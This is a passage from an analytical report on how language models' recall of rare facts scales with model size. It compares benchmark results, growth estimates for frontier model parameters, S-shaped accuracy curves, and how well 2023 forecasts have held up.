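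*S* is also a loose proxy for the rarity of a fact, because it counts works on a topic and the model chooses which ten to list. A model can do well on a rare topic by recalling its few famous papers. The real papers that models recalled had a median citation count of 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, a tenfold increase in size cut the median by a little over half. At that rate, cutting the median tenfold would take about 700 times as many parameters, far more than the factor of two needed for a topic ten times rarer.

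The two factors measure different things, and the 700 is probably too high as a measure of what models can recall, because models tend to list famous papers first even when they can recall obscure ones. Still, the 700 is a good reason not to conclude from the formula that facts ten times rarer need only twice the parameters.

### Growth in size and improvement at a fixed size

Any rise in parametric accuracy has two parts, a gain from larger models and a gain among models of the same size:

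yearly gain = *b* × log₁₀(yearly growth in parameters) + *c*

Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes provide both numbers. Accuracy rises by about 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, so *b* = 15.9. At a fixed size it rises by 0.13 points a month, so *c* is about 1.6 points a year, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 4.0. If the number of parameters doubles every year, the expected gain is:

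15.9 × 0.301 + 1.6 ≈ 4.8 + 1.6 = 6.4 points

About three-quarters of that gain comes from model size. If models stopped growing, the gain would be 1.6 points a year, or possibly zero. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether the largest models are still getting bigger.

Frontier language models grew for a long time, then shrank. According to Erdil, in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, the largest GPT model grew from 117 million parameters with GPT-1 to 175 billion with GPT-3 and an estimated 1.8 trillion with GPT-4. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, but did not expect the shrinking to last.

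GPT-4.5, OpenAI's next attempt at a very large model, was widely seen as a disappointment, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each GPT being far larger than the last. The consultancy Omdia estimates that the largest models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, according to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*.

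Other evidence suggests that models are getting larger again. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports Musk as saying that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, and would launch in early 2026. xAI was still releasing versions of Grok 4 that July. Among the open-weight models in this literature, the largest grew from BLOOM's 176 billion parameters in mid-2022 to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion in April 2026, or about 80% a year. Much of that growth was open-weight models catching up with closed ones, since GPT-4, released three years before V4 Pro, was probably larger.

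Computing power would allow faster growth. In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and expects the scale-up to continue through 2030. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used for each token multiplied by the amount of text. If companies expanded both equally, each would grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, a year.

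The table applies these growth rates to Li's slope. The last column gives the time to grow from 1.6 trillion parameters to 50 trillion, the size that *Predictable Confabulations* estimates for the topic with 32 works.

| Yearly growth in parameters | Points a year from size | Years to 50 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Omdia's estimate) | 0.3 | 71 |
| 80% (largest open-weight models) | 4.1 | 6 |
| 100% (doubling) | 4.8 | 5 |
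| 124% (half of the growth in computation) | 5.6 | 4 |

The same formula can therefore give a forecast of four years or 71 years. Nobody can say which row describes the leading closed models without knowing their sizes.

Without thinking, GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's test and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, a gain of 14 points in about three years. These scores don't show whether models of a fixed size improved, because GPT-5.5 may also be larger. The gain would imply that GPT-5.5 is 7.6 times as large as GPT-4 if models of a fixed size did not improve, but only 3.7 times as large if they improved by 1.6 points a year. Part of the gain may also come from guessing, since GPT-4 declined to answer about half of the tier 6 questions and GPT-5.5 declined almost none.

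### Does recall of rare facts improve more slowly?

Among models of the same size, scores have clearly risen faster on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, than on the rare-fact probes. Li found gains of about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and 1.6 on the probes. If a model scored 50% on both tests, a new model of the same size a year later would score about 74% on GPQA Diamond and 51.6% on the probes. It would make about 48% fewer errors on GPQA Diamond and 3% fewer on the probes.

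For the best models of any size, which trends can be extrapolated depends on how one measures progress. The simplest measure is the change in percentage points. Another is the change in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a score *p*, which gives more weight to gains near 0% and 100%, where each further point usually takes more effort. A third is the share of errors that the newer model removed, counting every answer that is not correct as an error.

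The table compares three pairs of models, each on two sets of questions. These are either questions about rarer facts and questions about less rare ones, or a factual test and a headline benchmark. The GPQA Diamond scores are from Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Models | Test | Scores | Points | Log-odds | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to GPT-4 | Head-to-Tail, head | 29.4 to 40.3 | +10.9 | +0.48 | 15% |
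| ChatGPT to GPT-4 | Head-to-Tail, tail | 9.5 to 19.0 | +9.5 | +0.80 | 10% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 | Li's tier 5 | 67 to 95 | +28 | +2.24 | 85% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 | Li's tier 6 (rarer) | 26 to 67 | +41 | +1.75 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro | GPQA Diamond | 86.4 to 91.9 | +5.5 | +0.58 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 54.5 to 72.1 | +17.6 | +0.77 | 39% |

From ChatGPT to GPT-4, accuracy on rarely documented facts rose slightly less than accuracy on well-documented ones in percentage points, but much more in log-odds. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, the rarer tier gained more points but less in log-odds, and a much larger share of its errors remained. Between the two Gemini models, scores rose by three times as many points on SimpleQA Verified as on GPQA Diamond, but the newer model removed almost the same share of errors on both.

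Gains measured in percentage points look larger on tests with scores near the middle of the range, where they have the most room to move. GPQA Diamond could not have gained 17.6 points from 86.4%, because its score would have exceeded 100%. Gains measured as the share of errors removed tend to look larger on tests that are nearly solved, because a few points can remove most of the remaining errors.

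Log-odds are the best choice for a forecast based on *Predictable Confabulations*, because in its formula a tenfold increase in model size adds 1.48 to the log-odds at any level of rarity. But log-odds exaggerate progress when accuracy is near zero, because a few lucky guesses can double a score. The share of errors removed is more useful to someone who relies on the answers.

None of the three measures supports a general claim that the best models improve more slowly on rare facts. However, three pairs of models are a small sample, and changes in how often models decline to answer affect the first two measures.

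Broad capability indexes can also rise without a matching gain in recall. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. GPT-5 scored 12.5 points above GPT-4.1 on the index, nearly a year's progress in under four months. On Li's probes, however, GPT-5 with thinking scored 76.5% and GPT-4.1 77.2%. GPT-4.1 guessed more, so GPT-5 may well recall as many facts or more, but any gain in recall was much smaller than one would expect from the index.

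### Why a rare tier looks flat before it climbs

An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the bottom, so early results on rare facts can look hopeless. The formula from *Predictable Confabulations* predicts these qualities for its climate change and rural school dropout topics:

| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 |
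| 10 billion | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 100 billion | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 1 trillion | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 10 trillion | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 100 trillion | 0.99 | 0.95 |

On the rare topic, accuracy rises by only 0.04 between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, but by 0.31 between 100 billion and 1 trillion. A straight line through the first two values would reach 0.9 only after about 24 more tenfold increases in model size, whereas the curve reaches it at 33 trillion parameters. On the common topic, accuracy rises fastest at smaller model sizes, and models above a trillion parameters have little left to gain.

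Small models do behave as if they were at the bottom of such a curve. *LMEnt* trained models of several sizes on the same text. The larger ones recalled frequent facts better but did hardly any better on facts that appeared in fewer than 100 passages. In the references study, SourceVerify could confirm only about a tenth of the references Llama 3.2 1B listed. When asked about political science, the model gave nine references, eight of them to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years.

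Li's overall score rises in a nearly straight line for a related reason. It averages seven tiers, each with its own S-shaped curve, and when one tier levels off near 100%, the next is already climbing. The average is therefore easier to extrapolate than any single tier, but only until the test runs out of harder tiers. Li asks when tier 7 will saturate and predicts that accuracy on it should keep rising if factual capacity continues to grow with model size. Lucky guesses and mislabeled questions account for much of the current tier 7 scores, so the prediction will be hard to check until someone corrects for both.

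If the tail is defined as the questions that current models get wrong, current models will always score zero on it, however quickly models improve. Suppose each year's best model can answer a fifth of the questions that the previous year's best model got wrong. If researchers rebuild their test every year from the latest failures, each new model will score 20%. A chart of those scores would be flat, although each model knows more than the last. Tier 7 is defined this way, as the questions that all six of Li's reference models missed.

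Researchers can avoid the problem by reusing the same questions, or by defining rarity with a count that does not depend on models, such as the number of documents that state a fact. Even then, rarity has no natural cutoff, so models that came to recall every fact stated in ten documents could still fail on facts stated in one.

### How the forecasts of 2023 have held up

Kandpal and colleagues projected in 2023 that BLOOM would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on rare questions from Natural Questions. Nobody appears to have repeated that test on today's leading models, but indirect evidence suggests this projection was far too high for later models.

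GPT-5.5 answers 95% of Li's tier 5 and 67% of tier 6, which consists of questions that a model with a trillion parameters got wrong. Its size is secret, but even the top of Li's wide range for it, 15.1 trillion parameters, is about 66,000 times smaller than the quintillion estimated in 2023. The formula from *Predictable Confabulations* gives 33 to 50 trillion parameters for high-quality recall on a very rare topic, about 20,000 to 30,000 times fewer than the 2023 estimate. The tests differ and define rarity differently, so these ratios are rough, but the choice of questions alone can hardly explain a gap this large.

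The forecast probably failed for two reasons. BLOOM may have been near the bottom of the S-shaped curve on these questions, where a straight line overestimates the size needed. Later models were also trained on far more text for each parameter, because training computation has grown much faster than parameter counts. This need not conflict with Li's flat trend at a fixed size, because the models in that analysis start in September 2023, more than a year after BLOOM, and much of the improvement in training may have come before then.

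The newer estimate of 50 trillion deserves somewhat more trust because it uses a curve that can bend and extrapolates to about 120 times the size of the largest model in the fit, compared with nearly six million times for the BLOOM line. However, its authors warn that the references in their test may be better represented in training text than other facts.

Kandpal and colleagues' recommendations from 2023 have held up better than their numerical forecast. They considered retrieval a more promising way to improve recall of rare facts than larger models, and search has since raised accuracy much faster than increases in model size have. They also suggested training on the same text several times, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's later finding that models store facts more fully after many exposures.

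Model size was also hard to predict. Erdil points out that if the trend after GPT-3 had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by late 2024. Instead, they had become about ten times smaller than GPT-4. A forecaster who extrapolated that trend would have predicted recall badly over the next two years, even knowing exactly how recall depends on size.

### Which trends are steady enough to project

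Stored knowledge is the best candidate for extrapolation, because its link with model size holds across many companies and several years. The finding that it improves little or not at all at a fixed size also held up in every check in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. But the trend only predicts what would happen if models grew. Companies may decide that training on very obscure facts is not worth the cost. A reader commenting on that analysis predicts that they will, and that they will prefer synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If so, a larger model might recall no more rare facts than a smaller one does now.

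There is less historical data on how well models recall stored facts. Calderon and colleagues expect most future gains to come from recall, and suggest that post-training and thinking may play a central part. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled 79% of the facts in their test and Gemini 3 Pro recalled 87%. Two more gains of that size would take a model past the 98% that Gemini 3 Pro had stored, so the trend on that test must slow soon. Recall of rarer facts has more room to improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

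Thinking also doesn't always help. In *Predictable Confabulations*, it raised the quality of Qwen3 8B's references from 0.05 to 0.11, but lowered the quality of Qwen3 14B's by 0.05 and Qwen3 32B's by 0.07. Perhaps thinking helps most when related facts lead to the answer, as with the kings of Nepal, and less when the answer is an exact title or identifier, which related facts are less likely to reveal.

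The rate of guessing should not be extrapolated, because it can change abruptly from one release to the next. Of the questions GPT-4.1 mini failed to answer correctly on Li's three hardest tiers, it gave a wrong answer to 98% to 99% rather than declining. For GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released less than four months later, the figure was only 3% to 4%. Extrapolating from OpenAI's earlier scores on AA-Omniscience would also have missed the fall in guessing with GPT-6 Astra. The next release could guess more often or less often, depending on what the company rewards in training, which makes any forecast of net scores uncertain too.

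Search has improved quickly, but its accuracy has a different limit, which is what people have written down. Once a system can find and read every relevant page, better models and search engines add little. Some details in the test on African companies, for example, were not on any page that the researchers could find. A forecast for search-assisted answers therefore needs an estimate of how many rare facts will go online, which the model trends don't provide.
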